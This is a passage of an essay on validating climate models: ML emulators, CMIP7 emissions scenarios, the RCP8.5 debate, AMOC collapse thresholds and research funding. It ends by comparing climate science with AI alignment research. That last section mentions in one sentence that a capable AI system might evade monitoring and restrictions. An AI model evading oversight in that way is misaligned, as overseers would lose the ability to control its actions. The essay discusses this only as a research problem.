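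A model that slightly underestimates variability will greatly underestimate how often extremes occur. On a bell curve, about 0.135% of days are at least three standard deviations above average. If a model's variability is 5% too small, only 0.079% of its days reach that threshold, about 40% too few. If its variability is 10% too small, it produces about two-thirds too few. Real weather does not follow a bell curve exactly, but the same effect occurs.

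A single decade contains too few extremes for a good test, so ClimateBench calculates most of its measures of extremes over the whole historical period. It labels these measures in-sample because a learned model may have trained on the same heatwaves and storms.

### Ancient climates and perfect-model tests

The third tier tests models under conditions far from the present. Every model must simulate the last ice age, and simulations of two warmer periods, 127,000 and 6,000 years ago, are optional. Watson-Parris and colleagues leave out the Pliocene and the Eocene because carbon dioxide levels before the oldest ice cores are too uncertain. They compare models with the original proxy records rather than with global reconstructions that rely partly on climate models.

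Researchers also put learned models through a *perfect-model test*, in which they treat one physical model's simulation as if it were the real world. They give the learned model only the past of that simulated world, use it to predict the future, and compare the prediction with the simulated outcome. They can score a forecast for 2050 immediately, because the simulation has already reached 2050.

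A learned model could pass such a test by luck. If three simulated planets all warmed by 0.2 °C per decade up to 2014, a learned model that extends the trend would predict 0.7 °C of further warming by 2050 on each of them. If the planets then warmed by 1.3, 0.9 and 0.6 °C, its forecast would look good on the third planet but be 0.6 °C too low on the first. ClimateBench therefore provides three simulated worlds with very different climate sensitivities, CESM2 (about 5.2 °C), MPI-ESM (3.6 °C) and GISS ModelE2 (2.3 °C), though only the CESM2 test is compulsory.

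CESM2 is a demanding choice because the original version and the corrected one, which has an ECS of 3.9 °C, both reproduced twentieth-century warming. A learned model could hardly distinguish the two versions from global temperature alone, so it would need to use something else, such as differences in their clouds.

Passing all three tests would be impressive, but it would show only that a learned model can predict the future of simulated worlds. The tests cannot reveal an error that all three physical models share, such as leaving out meltwater from Antarctica.

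### Emissions paths left out of training

Two studies have already run tests much like this. In *Do Machine Learning Climate Models Work in Changing Climate Dynamics?*, Navarro, Li and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to predict the temperature and rainfall that five physical models produce for given emissions. They trained the networks on the simulated past and three of four future emissions paths, then tested them on the fourth. The table shows how much the temperature error changed from a baseline in which they left out the second-lowest path. Each range covers the five physical models.

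| Path left out | U-Net | ConvLSTM | ClimaX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest emissions | +45 to +67% | −4 to +2% | +30 to +135% |
| Second highest | −25 to −11% | −1 to +1% | −1 to +15% |
| Highest emissions | +28 to +69% | −4 to +2% | −1 to +37% |

The largest error increase for rainfall was 137%. U-Net and ClimaX did much worse when the path left out of training was at either end of the range, where they had to extrapolate. They did far better when it lay between paths in the training data. ConvLSTM's error hardly changed in any of the tests. For 2015–2023, which is close to the training data, most networks did no worse than in the baseline.

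In a stricter follow-up, *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026) trained the networks only on simulations of 1850–2014 and tested them on the lowest and highest emissions paths up to 2100. The rainfall error rose by at most 8.44%, while the temperature error fell slightly for U-Net and ConvLSTM.

This probably isn't much better news than the earlier result. The networks' errors were between 0.8 and 1.1 even on the period they had trained on, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for the best networks of this kind. The 8.44% increase is a rise from 0.79 to 0.86. A network that predicts poorly to begin with has little accuracy to lose, and the paper acknowledges that its networks were underfitted. ClimaX was the most accurate of the three but lost the most accuracy under new conditions, even though its earlier training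 had included CMIP6 simulations of the past.

The most direct remedy is to train a network on examples in which the usual correlations do not hold. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, report that earlier versions of ACE responded unphysically to a large change in only sea temperature or only carbon dioxide. They ran new physical simulations in which the two varied independently, and trained ACE on these and some of the old data. The new version handled a wider range of conditions than two earlier versions combined, and it needed fewer training examples than either.

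Carbon dioxide and sea temperature rose together in the observations, so Clark and colleagues had to use a physical model to generate examples in which they change independently. A network trained on these examples also learns how the physical model represents clouds. It can simulate a warmer world with far less computation, but it can't provide an independent check on how the clouds respond.

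## Human choices and abrupt changes, which the tests reach least

To project the climate in 2100, a model needs an assumed path of future emissions. That path depends on elections, fuel prices and inventions, which no test of clouds or ocean heat helps to predict. Parts of the climate may also shift abruptly once warming or meltwater pushes them past a threshold, and modern instruments have never recorded a collapse of the Atlantic current that scientists worry about most.

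### Seven emissions paths

A climate projection is conditional on an assumed emissions path. Energy researchers and economists produce the path, starting with a storyline about population, economic growth, technology and policy. They run the storyline through an integrated assessment model, which simulates the economy, energy and land use to calculate emissions year by year. Climate models then take those emissions as a fixed input.

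Since Hansen's three scenarios, researchers have produced several larger sets, each of which has to start from actual emissions. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest set, which has seven paths. Earlier sets included worlds without any climate policy, while the new one starts from current policies and includes futures in which governments keep, strengthen or abandon them. The figures in the table come from *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026).

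| Scenario | Assumption | Net CO₂, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100, with 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | 3,820 | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
| High-to-low | High until mid-century, then net zero by 2100 | 2,566 | 2.8 (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium-to-low | Medium until 2040, then net zero by 2100 | 1,757 | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
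| Low | Warming likely stays below 2 °C | 673 | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-negative | Late cuts, then large-scale removal of CO₂ | 384 | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) |
| Very low | Cuts as fast as is plausible | 310 | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |

The central estimates for the previous set ran from 1.5 to 4.7 °C, so the range has narrowed at both ends, mostly at the top. Uncertainty about the physics still spreads the estimates as much as the choice of path does. The highest and lowest central estimates differ by 1.7 °C, and the range for the High path alone is 1.8 °C wide. Hausfather used a simple climate model adjusted to match the IPCC's 2021 estimate of climate sensitivity, because modelling centres have only begun to run the full CMIP7 models. If Gyuleva and colleagues are right that the transient response is higher, most of these numbers are too low.

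Van Vuuren and colleagues require each path to be plausible, which they define as having a non-negligible likelihood, but they attach no probabilities and do not intend even the Medium path as the most likely one. Researchers have published probabilistic emissions projections, but these depend on judgements on which researchers disagree. All seven paths also assume that warming does no damage to harvests or economies, so that researchers who later calculate the damage do not count it twice. This assumption is hardest to believe in the High path, where the damage would be greatest.

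CMIP7 will also have most models calculate the concentration of carbon dioxide from emissions, whereas in earlier rounds every model used the same given concentrations. This means the results will include *carbon feedbacks*, such as warmer soils and seas absorbing less of what people emit. Adding about 7.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the air raises its concentration by one part per million. If half of the High path's emissions stay in the air, they add about 245 parts per million, and if 60% stay, about 294. The same human choices could therefore lead to forcing that differs by roughly 0.4 watts per square metre.

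### The dispute over RCP8.5

RCP8.5 was the highest pathway in the set researchers published in 2011. Its name refers to a forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. In this pathway, carbon dioxide emissions triple and coal use rises fivefold by then. When researchers chose it, it lay at about the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy.

Many papers nevertheless called it "business as usual", as if it would happen unless governments acted. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, asked their colleagues to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. In 2017, other critics had already doubted that the world has enough recoverable coal for it. Van Vuuren, a leading designer of such scenarios, agrees about the label. "It's never been a likely outcome," he told McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*. The 90th percentile is also easy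 to misread. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* points out that nobody designed the underlying scenarios to be equally likely, so a path that exceeds 90% of them does not necessarily have a 10% chance of being exceeded.

The group that makes the climate scenarios, which is separate from the IPCC, judged the successor to RCP8.5 implausible because renewable energy had become cheap, governments had adopted climate policies and emissions had grown more slowly. After that judgment, President Trump wrote in May 2026 that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. The IPCC had made no such admission.

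The best defence of RCP8.5 is that, as an experiment, it produces changes large enough to distinguish from natural swings. Suppose rainfall in some region increases by 3% per degree of warming, while natural swings shift its 20-year average by 5%. At 1.6 °C of warming the increase is about 5%, too small to tell from a natural swing, but at 4.7 °C it is 14%. Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, adds that the IPCC could describe a world 4 °C warmer only because enough models had reached 4 °C, and in practice they did so only on the highest path. Strong carbon feedbacks or a high climate sensitivity could also bring similar warming from lower emissions.

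Another of Schmidt's arguments is weaker. Ice-sheet models driven by RCP8.5 still simulated slower melting in Greenland than was actually occurring. He suggests that an exaggerated forcing may therefore give the more realistic result, but that relies on the error in the forcing cancelling the error in the models.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Roger Pielke Jr., one of the harshest critics, replied under Schmidt's post that extreme scenarios have many legitimate scientific uses. Schmidt concedes that banks and consultants used CMIP6 projections as if they were real predictions. The critics are right about how people presented RCP8.5, but that does not make the simulations useless.

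It is harder to say how much of the fall at the top of the range is due to progress. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster credit policy and technology with about 0.7 °C of the 1.7 °C difference between RCP8.5 and the new Medium path. They get this figure by comparing the Medium path with the average scenario without new climate policy, which reached about 3.5 °C, but they admit that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. The high projections may also have helped to prevent the emissions they assumed, by alarming people into making cuts.

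Pielke thinks the new set is still too high. *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C* (Pielke, 2026) starts with 1,318 published scenarios and keeps those whose fossil-fuel emissions grow from 2005 to 2050 at close to the rate implied by observations and International Energy Agency (IEA) outlooks. Their median warming in 2100 is 2.1 °C, and CMIP7's Medium path lies just outside the group. But the median rises to 2.7 °C if the benchmark is the IEA outlook in which current policies stay in place. The median also has the same problem as the 90th percentile, because it depends on which scenarios researchers chose to write.

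A lower emissions path could still lead to large warming. Hausfather gives the Medium path about a 3% chance of reaching 4 °C by 2100 and a 25% chance by 2150.

### How the Atlantic overturning could collapse

These percentages come from a model in which temperature responds smoothly to forcing, but the *Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (AMOC) may change abruptly. In this circulation, warm, salty water flows north near the surface, cools until it is dense enough to sink in the far north, and returns south at depth. The heat it carries keeps northwestern Europe mild.

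The current also carries the salt that helps its water sink. If rain or melting ice dilutes the northern Atlantic, less water sinks and the current slows. It then brings less salt, which dilutes the north further. This *salt feedback* can produce a threshold, as the oceanographer Henry Stommel showed in 1961 with a model of two connected boxes of water.

In a simple version, let q₀ be the flow that the temperature difference alone would drive, and let s be the amount by which fresh water reduces it, so q = q₀ − s. The flow also flushes the fresh water away. In a steady state, flushing (q times s) balances the supply of fresh water, h:

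q(q₀ − q) = h, so q = ½[q₀ + √(q₀² − 4h)]

If q₀ is 20, the flow falls from 20 to 15 as h rises from 0 to 75, then to 12 at h = 96 and 10 at h = 100. Beyond 100, the expression under the root is negative and no steady northward flow exists, so the circulation collapses into a weak reversed flow. The reversed flow is also stable at much smaller values of h, so removing the last bit of added fresh water would not restart the current. An observer who saw only the decline from 20 to 15 could easily fail to foresee the collapse.

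In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) tested whether a full climate model would behave this way. They held greenhouse gases at preindustrial levels in an older version of CESM and added fresh water to the North Atlantic extremely slowly for 2,200 simulated years. Around model year 1758, the circulation collapsed from 10 sverdrups to 2 within a century (one sverdrup is a million cubic metres of water per second), while the added fresh water increased by only 0.03 sverdrups. Several European cities cooled by 5 to 15 °C.

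The model needed about 80 times as much fresh water as Greenland's ice now supplies. Van Westen and colleagues attribute this partly to errors in the model's rainfall, and think the real circulation may be much closer to its threshold. Their experiment is good evidence that a threshold can persist in a model that includes winds, sea ice and weather, but we can learn little from it about when the real ocean might reach one.

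### Dating a collapse from statistics

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, tried to estimate the date without a climate model. Close to a threshold, the forces that return a system to its usual state weaken. A chance disturbance then pushes it further and lasts longer. If k is the strength of the pull back and σ the strength of the disturbances, then

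variance = σ²/2k, and correlation between one month and the next = e^(−k/12)

with k measured per year. Both should rise as k falls, and they are known as *early-warning signals*. If conditions approach the threshold at a steady pace, k² falls in a straight line, and extending the line to zero gives the date.

Direct measurements of the overturning began only in 2004, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used a substitute, or *fingerprint*. They took sea surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 and subtracted twice the global average to remove general warming. Both signals had left their normal range by about 1970. In one of two calculations, k² started to fall in 1924 and would reach zero in 2057. That calculation has k dropping from 3.1 to 2.1 by 1995, which raises the variance by 46% and the monthly correlation from 0.77 to 0.84. Their preferred calculation gave 2065, with a 95%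 interval of 2037 to 2109.

That interval holds only if the method's assumptions do. When they subtracted the global average once instead of twice, the date moved to 2123, outside the original interval, and the new interval ran from 2075 to 2288. They had chosen the factor of two to match other estimates of the overturning, which showed a decline between 1957 and 2004. But whether the overturning has declined is disputed, and *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) argues that it has not. If that is right, the temperatures south of Greenland partly record something other than the strength of the overturning.

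The calculation also assumes that the disturbances are random from month to month. If winds over the Atlantic began to blow in longer spells, temperature anomalies would last longer too, and the formula would show a weaker pull even if the pull had not changed. The straight line assumes that the approach to the threshold continues at the same pace, but future emissions may speed it up or slow it down.

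Van Westen and colleagues tested the method on their simulated collapse, whose date they knew. The method worked when the variance and the correlation both rose during the 150 years analysed, as they do in the real record. But most 150-year windows did not give an accurate date. In an earlier test, *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (2014), Boulton, Allison and Lenton found warnings up to 250 years before the collapse in a full climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

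False alarms are also possible. *Recent and early 20th century destabilization of the subpolar North Atlantic* reports that shells from the early twentieth century show signs that the region was losing stability, but the overturning did not collapse afterwards. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen give a reason to worry about a collapse, but its date is much less certain than their interval suggests.

### Whether the models are too stable

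The IPCC judged in 2021, with medium confidence, that the Atlantic overturning circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. That judgment relied heavily on CMIP models, in which the circulation generally weakens but does not shut down.

The strongest support came later, from Jonathan Baker and colleagues in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (2025). They examined 34 climate models under extreme greenhouse gas levels and large additions of fresh water. The overturning weakened but survived in every case. Winds over the Southern Ocean pull deep water to the surface, and water has to sink elsewhere to replace it. The Atlantic could stop supplying that water only if the Pacific took over. Sinking did begin in the Pacific in almost all the models, but it was too weak to replace all the water that rose.

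This mechanism supports the result beyond the agreement among models, but the models may share an error that favours stability. Observations indicate that the overturning carries salt into the Atlantic at its southern edge, so a slower current would bring in less salt, which would slow it further. In many CMIP models, the current initially carries salt out instead. According to van Westen and colleagues, the salt transport in the average CMIP6 simulation does not reverse until about 2075, which leaves little time for this feedback to cause a collapse by 2100. Many models also leave out meltwater from ice sheets.

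The size of the salt transport might give better warning than temperature statistics. In the 2024 simulation, it reached its most extreme value about 25 years before the collapse. Reconstructions of the real ocean show it moving in that direction over the past 40 years, but they are too short to show how far it still is from that extreme. The signal has also been shown to precede only one collapse, in the simulation that van Westen and colleagues used to develop it.

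Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) questioned whether the Atlantic overturning has a single collapse threshold in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*. The current estimate of that threshold is 4 °C of global warming, with a range of 1.4 to 8 °C. In their simulations, a stabilising process had time to act when forcing rose slowly, but when carbon dioxide rose faster, the overturning collapsed at about 2 °C. If the real ocean behaves this way, the 2024 experiment, with its very slow forcing, may make the circulation look safer than it is. Such behaviour would also limit one defence of RCP8.5, Schmidt's claim that how a model reached 4 °C is "basically irrelevant". That may be true of heatwaves, but it would be false of the overturning.

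The tests that support projections of average warming do little to settle this. The past projections that did well covered decades without a collapse, so a model with a threshold in the wrong place could still have passed. The direct record is too short even to show a trend, since detecting a decline with 90% confidence would take 29 to 67 years of data, according to the review *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic*. An emergent constraint needs models that differ in the outcome, and few of them simulate a collapse. A neural network trained on data since 1979 has no collapse to learn from.

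Greenland warmed suddenly many times during the last ice age, and researchers connect these episodes with switches in the Atlantic overturning circulation. This is evidence that the circulation can switch. But large ice sheets surrounded the North Atlantic then, so researchers cannot tell from these episodes how much warming or meltwater would cause a switch today.

### Reporting a risk without a probability

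The IPCC uses terms such as "likely" and "very unlikely" for probabilities, and terms such as "medium confidence" to grade the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. Medium confidence that the overturning will not collapse before 2100 therefore can't be converted into a percentage, such as a 50% chance of collapse. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen report the same judgement as "very unlikely", which in the IPCC's vocabulary means a chance below 10%, and this added precision makes the risk sound better understood than it is.

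Counting how often the overturning collapses in simulations gives only a rough probability unless there are many runs. *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026) cites an experiment in which one model ran a moderate emissions scenario ten times and the overturning collapsed in two of the runs. That suggests a probability of 20%, but the 95% interval is about 3 to 56%. If the true figure were 1%, estimating it to within a tenth of its value would take almost 10,000 runs. Rare-event methods reduce the number of runs needed by copying the runs that move towards a collapse and dropping those that move away, while keeping track of how improbable each one is. They could produce a precise probability for a given model and emissions path, but if the model is too stable, that probability would still be too low.

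The threshold range of 1.4 to 8 °C openly reflects researchers' uncertainty, but it gives planners hardly any guidance about the date. It starts at about the present level of human-induced warming and ends well above anything expected by 2100 on the High path. Researchers can still describe what a collapse would do. In the 2024 simulation, parts of Europe cooled by more than 3 °C per decade, and van Westen and colleagues conclude that no realistic adaptation could cope with that. Their warning is conditional, like an emissions scenario. A government can act on it without knowing the odds, just as it can check whether a power grid would survive a storm that nobody expects.

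## How effort is divided among theory, simulation and observation

Climate scientists could learn more about the Atlantic overturning by working on its theory, building better models or measuring the ocean for longer. Nobody seems to have worked out how the field as a whole divides its people and money among the three. No agency publishes a count of climate theorists, but a few budgets give a rough idea.

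### What the budgets measure

The U.S. Global Change Research Program's *Our Changing Planet* (2024) lists what American agencies spend on research into climate and other global environmental change. In fiscal year 2023 the total was $4.22 billion, and 43% of it ($1.81 billion) went to NASA, which builds and flies research satellites. NASA also runs climate models, including the one behind Hansen's 1988 projections, and other agencies pay for field measurements, so NASA's share is not the share spent on observation. The total also leaves out weather satellites and the Department of Energy's supercomputers, although climate scientists depend on both.

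Changes over time are even harder to interpret. Figures in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025) imply that NASA's share fell from 74% in 1990 to 42% in 2023, but each agency decides what to count. In inflation-adjusted dollars, the National Science Foundation reported $267 million for 2020 and $709 million for 2021, while the Department of the Interior's figure rose from $41 million to $222 million. Research programmes rarely grow that fast, so the agencies probably began counting work they were already doing. There are no figures after 2023.

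One agency, NSF, does divide its spending by kind of work. The table shows its actual spending in 2021, taken from its *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)*.

| Category | Spending ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 178 | 31% |
| Understanding of Earth and human systems | 331 | 58% |
| Modelling | 47 | 8% |
| Adaptation | 12 | 2% |

"Understanding" is the closest category to theory, but it also includes research on past climates, analysis of instrument records, some modelling and studies of how societies respond to extreme weather. Theory in the narrow sense could be a small part of it. NSF accounts for less than a fifth of the programme's money and mostly funds university research, so its shares are weak evidence of how NASA divides its spending.

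Funding figures give another rough comparison. NASA's 2025 budget request included $2.4 billion for Earth science and observations, according to Hill Heat's *A Review of the President's Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Request* (2024). In the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *A CERN for Climate Change*, the physicist Tim Palmer said a new international modelling initiative would cost perhaps $100 million a year, which he called modest compared with the cost of a space telescope. That is about 4% of the NASA request. There are also few modelling centres to fund. Hourdin's survey of tuning covered 23, and a round of CMIP has about 40 models, some from the same centre.

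Theory costs even less. If a theorist costs $250,000 a year, Palmer's $100 million would pay 400 of them for a year. A field could have as many theorists as modellers and still spend very little on theory.

### Held's ladder of models

Isaac Held, a theorist at the US government laboratory where Manabe worked, thought the balance was wrong. In *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling* (2005), he argued that climate scientists were building models faster than they could explain them. We usually understand a complicated system by relating it to simpler ones, so Held wanted a hierarchy of models in which each step adds one source of complexity and researchers study every step in depth.

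Biologists can study simpler organisms such as bacteria, fruit flies and mice, and because these share ancestors with humans, much of what they learn carries over. They also concentrate on a few species. Held thought that molecular biology would have advanced far more slowly if every biologist had studied a favourite insect. Climate scientists have only a handful of other planets with atmospheres, each with its own peculiarities, so they have to build the simpler systems themselves. They then have to persuade colleagues to spend years on them, which is harder than it is for biologists because colleagues can dispute how a system was designed.

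The energy-balance equation would be near the bottom of such a ladder, with Manabe and Wetherald's single column of air a little higher. Held's candidate for the field's *E. coli* was a model from 1956 with two layers of air and no water vapour. Further up is Frierson and co-workers' model of a rotating planet with a uniform surface. Water vapour in this model releases heat when it condenses, but it doesn't form clouds or affect radiation. When they ran the model with three formulas for convection, the band of heavy tropical rain had a different structure each time. Only the formula had changed, so researchers could look for the part of it that controls the rain. Two full climate models differ in so many ways that comparing them rarely gives such a clear answer.

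Held accepts that modellers who only want good simulations may not need to understand the whole model if they can test every component separately. They can check the code for infrared radiation in clear air, for example, against very detailed calculations based on laboratory measurements. They have no comparable check for convection, so they try things out, guided by experience and taste. Held calls this tinkering and doesn't mean it as an insult. A modeller who knew which feature of a convection formula produces the false second band of rain in the Pacific would have fewer things to try.

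Held also blamed theorists, including himself, for making their simple models too elaborate, partly to compete with the full ones. Few of these simple models had been examined closely by more than two or three people, and without others to reproduce the results, nobody could be sure the calculations were right. He wanted fewer simple models and perhaps more full ones, to try out more of the choices modellers could have made.

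I find the argument persuasive, but the comparison with biology makes the hierarchy of climate models seem better grounded than it is. Evolution connects fruit flies to humans whether or not biologists understand how, whereas a simplified planet resembles the Earth only if the theorist was right about what to leave out. Checking that requires the full models and observations.

Fifteen years later Kerry Emanuel, a hurricane researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made a similar complaint. In *The Relevance of Theory for Contemporary Research in Atmospheres, Oceans, and Climate* (2020), he argued that large datasets and complicated codes take up more and more of researchers' time, asked whether the field is "computing too much and thinking too little", and called for a better balance between models, observations and theory. According to *In our quest for accurate simulations,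 are we computing too much* (2020), a blog post about the essay, he also thinks computing has displaced theory and physics in what students learn. If he is right, the shortage will get worse, because those students will later do the teaching.

### The hurricane that grew without its cloud formula

Hurricane research, Emanuel's own subject, has a good example of what theory can add. By the 1970s, computer models that included a parameterisation for cumulus clouds could produce a hurricane, and a common explanation was that heat released in the clouds drove the storm. MIT's *Hurricane Research History* recounts that Rosenthal accidentally switched this parameterisation off. The storm strengthened anyway, but it was sensitive to how much heat and moisture the air took up from the sea. Rosenthal published the result in 1978.

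The simulation had reproduced hurricanes without making clear what powered them. Douglas Lilly responded with a simple theory of a steady, circular storm but never published it. In 1985 Emanuel and Richard Rotunno worked on the same problem and discovered what Lilly had done. The theory treats the hurricane as a heat engine that takes in heat at the warm sea surface and gives it off in the cold air high above. Its maximum wind speed V is given by

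V² = (Cₖ/C_D) × (Tₛ − Tₒ)/Tₒ × (k* − k)

Tₛ is the temperature of the sea and Tₒ that of the air flowing out at the top, both in kelvin. Cₖ measures how readily heat passes from sea to air, and C_D measures the drag of the sea on the wind. The last term, k* − k, is the extra heat, including the heat held in its vapour, that each kilogram of air would contain if it came fully into balance with the sea.

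With a sea at 300 K, outflow at 200 K, a ratio Cₖ/C_D of 0.9 and a heat difference of 12,000 joules per kilogram, V² is 5,400, so the limit on wind speed is about 73 metres per second. Raising the heat difference by 10% raises this limit by only about 5%, because V is proportional to the square root of the heat difference. To learn that from a full model, a researcher would have to simulate many storms and fit a curve, and still wouldn't know whether the curve held in a warmer climate. The formula explains the result, but a real storm may not reach the limit, and someone still has to calculate how Tₒ and k will change.

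The theory began with an accident in a simulation, so the episode is hardly a case for theory alone. Simple theoretical solutions can also help modellers test simulations. The University of Reading's *Why should we keep working on theory and fluid dynamics* describes how theory explains the large circular currents of the subtropical oceans. The effect of the Earth's rotation changes with latitude, which squeezes the return flow into a narrow current on the western side. The more slowly the effect changes, the wider that current is. Modellers can compare their code's output with this exact solution to check whether the grid distorts the result.

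### The case for kilometre-scale models

Palmer and Stevens (2019), in *The scientific challenge of understanding and estimating climate change*, agree with much of this but still want the money to go into simulation. They write that confidence in the big picture comes mainly from physical reasoning and simple models. The most valuable result from the full models has been that none of the processes they added overturned the simple account.

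Palmer and Stevens think the same models are unfit for many regional questions. Even after tuning, the models' average surface temperatures differ by two to three times the warming observed so far. This isn't visible in graphs of warming, which show each model's change from its own average. Over wide areas, the error in present summer rainfall in three leading CMIP5 models is larger than the change they project, and in some places it is more than 20 times larger. After six generations of models in about 30 years, Palmer and Stevens doubt that small improvements will fix these errors.

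Palmer and Stevens propose global models with cells about one kilometre wide, which could simulate storm clouds and ocean eddies directly instead of through parameterisations. Shrinking the cells from 100 kilometres to one would take roughly a million times as much computing, and they want a coordinated international project with the urgency of the space race. They admit that nobody can work out from theory how much better the results would be, and say the only way to find out is to build the models. Their best evidence is weather forecasting, where finer grids have helped so much that nobody would go back to those of the 1980s.

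Weather forecasters, however, can check every improvement the next day. A kilometre-scale climate model might simulate storms and rainfall much better and still get climate sensitivity wrong, because a cell one kilometre wide cannot resolve a low cloud one kilometre wide. Modellers would still need formulas for such clouds, and for droplets and ice crystals at any grid spacing. Palmer and Stevens accept that some formulas will remain and want modellers to represent the uncertainty in them. Their proposal is therefore stronger for the questions they stress most, such as regional rainfall and extremes, than for narrowing the range of estimates of climate sensitivity.

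Palmer and Bjorn Stevens want more computing, but they also value theory. Stevens wrote the journal's summary of Emanuel's essay and used it to repeat the warning that researchers who neglect theory may use powerful computers badly. He and Palmer expect their models to give theorists better things to explain. They disagree more clearly with Held about the number of models. A million-fold increase in computing favours one or a few shared projects, while Held wanted to sample more of the possible models. With a single very good model, researchers would also have no spread of results across models to help them detect its errors.

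Bordoni, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The futures of climate modeling*, find that past successful predictions required several tools and steps, so they recommend keeping a variety of tools. The history in the previous sections supports this recommendation, but a funder with $100 million still has to choose what to fund.

### Measurements at risk

The most urgent funding problem is in observation. Forster and colleagues warn that public funding and geopolitical decisions threaten future satellite and ocean measurements of the Earth's energy imbalance. In 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress for much less science funding. The House bill gave NASA science $6 billion, $1.33 billion less than the year before but $2.1 billion more than the administration wanted (Hill Heat, 2025). The administration's request was therefore a cut of about 47%, though NASA science also includes astronomy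 and planetary missions.

The administration also proposed cutting the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's (NOAA) budget by almost a quarter and ending several programmes, including some in climate research. Congress resisted most of this, but Eco-Business' *Fisheries and climate research face deep cuts under Trump budget plan* reports that the latest plan again includes deep cuts to climate research. The White House budget office has also released some of NOAA's money quarterly instead of all at once, which makes long-term measurements harder to plan.

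Several of the tests described earlier depend on these instruments. Satellites supply the separate figures for absorbed sunlight and emitted infrared that count against the least sensitive models. If the satellites failed, researchers could still estimate the total imbalance from ocean heat, but not its two parts. Without the ocean measurements, they would find it much harder to tell a low sensitivity from delayed warming. Tests of warming per unit of forcing also depend on records of carbon dioxide concentration, such as the NOAA data that Forster and colleagues use.

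Even a short gap in satellite observations can do lasting damage to the record. Suppose a new instrument reads one watt per square metre higher than the old one. If both are in orbit together for a year, researchers can measure the difference and subtract it. If the old one fails first, they cannot easily separate that difference from a real change, because Earth's energy imbalance has been growing by only 0.44 watts per square metre per decade. Modellers can rerun a simulation later and theorists can return to an old problem, but researchers cannot go back to make an observation they missed.

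### What the shares can tell another field

Climate science divides its budget as it does in large part because of price, and a field that wanted to copy that division would have to take this into account. Satellites are expensive, and climate scientists have to keep paying for them because they cannot rerun the planet they are recording. In a field where researchers could cheaply repeat an experiment whenever they liked, observation might take a small share of the money and still supply most of the evidence.

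*Climbing down Charney's ladder* (Balaji, 2020) recounts that Arrhenius estimated the warming from carbon dioxide in 1896, but the computing that made climate simulation possible arrived only in the 1950s. The first modellers took the equations for motion, heat and radiation from physics. Those equations were not in doubt, although some of the theory of climate itself stayed unsettled into the 1960s. Current budgets do not include the two centuries or more of physics behind the equations, so a field that lacked such equations and copied climate science's current division of effort would spend too little on theory.

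The shares also don't show where additional money would do the most good. Held argued that they were wrong for climate science itself, and politics can change them for reasons unrelated to the science. The 2026 budget request for the Department of Energy directed much of its science cut at climate research but maintained funding for high-performance computing and AI, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2025). Such a budget would raise computing's share even if no climate scientist had asked for more simulation.

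## Alignment research compared with climate science, part by part

Alignment researchers face the access problem because nobody has yet built the very capable AI systems they want to make safe. *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, from the AI developer Anthropic, asks what research people can do today that will help make future systems safe. It adds that the worlds where this research matters will have been "radically transformed by AI development". Climate scientists know that the future they can't observe is the same planet with more carbon dioxide in its air, whereas alignment researchers don't know how the future system will work, what it will have access to or who will be running it.

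Most of today's leading systems are *language models*, neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and use tools. Developers reward outputs they like, rather than writing the rules of behaviour directly, and hope that what the network learns carries over to new situations.

Researchers try to get around the access problem in several ways. Some improve the training of current systems and hope that their methods will still work on stronger ones. Others study small examples of bad behaviour that they build themselves, although these may be unlike bad behaviour that arises on its own. A third group assumes that a system may be misaligned, so they monitor and restrict it, but a more capable system might evade these measures. Theorists try to work out what any powerful system would be like, but find it hard to tell whether they are making progress.

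### The case against analogies

Alignment researchers have thought about which sciences to imitate. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a series of essays in which Nora Ammann asks what counts as evidence in the field and which scientific metaphors mislead. But nobody seems to have proposed climate science as a model of method, so the part-by-part comparison below is new and critics have not yet examined it.

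Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, objects to most analogies for AI risk because people can choose one to suit the conclusion they already hold. A pessimist can compare a future AI to an invading alien species and an optimist can compare it to a well-raised child, but neither comparison is evidence about AI. Barnett would prefer that people describe how they expect AI systems to work and debate those descriptions directly.

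Comparing methods is less open to this objection, because it implies nothing about whether AI will be dangerous. But someone making the comparison can still pick the parts that match and ignore the rest. The best protection is to check each pair against studies of AI systems.

| Climate science | Nearest counterpart in alignment research |
|---|---|
| Physical laws, such as conservation of energy | Theories of agents and of learning |
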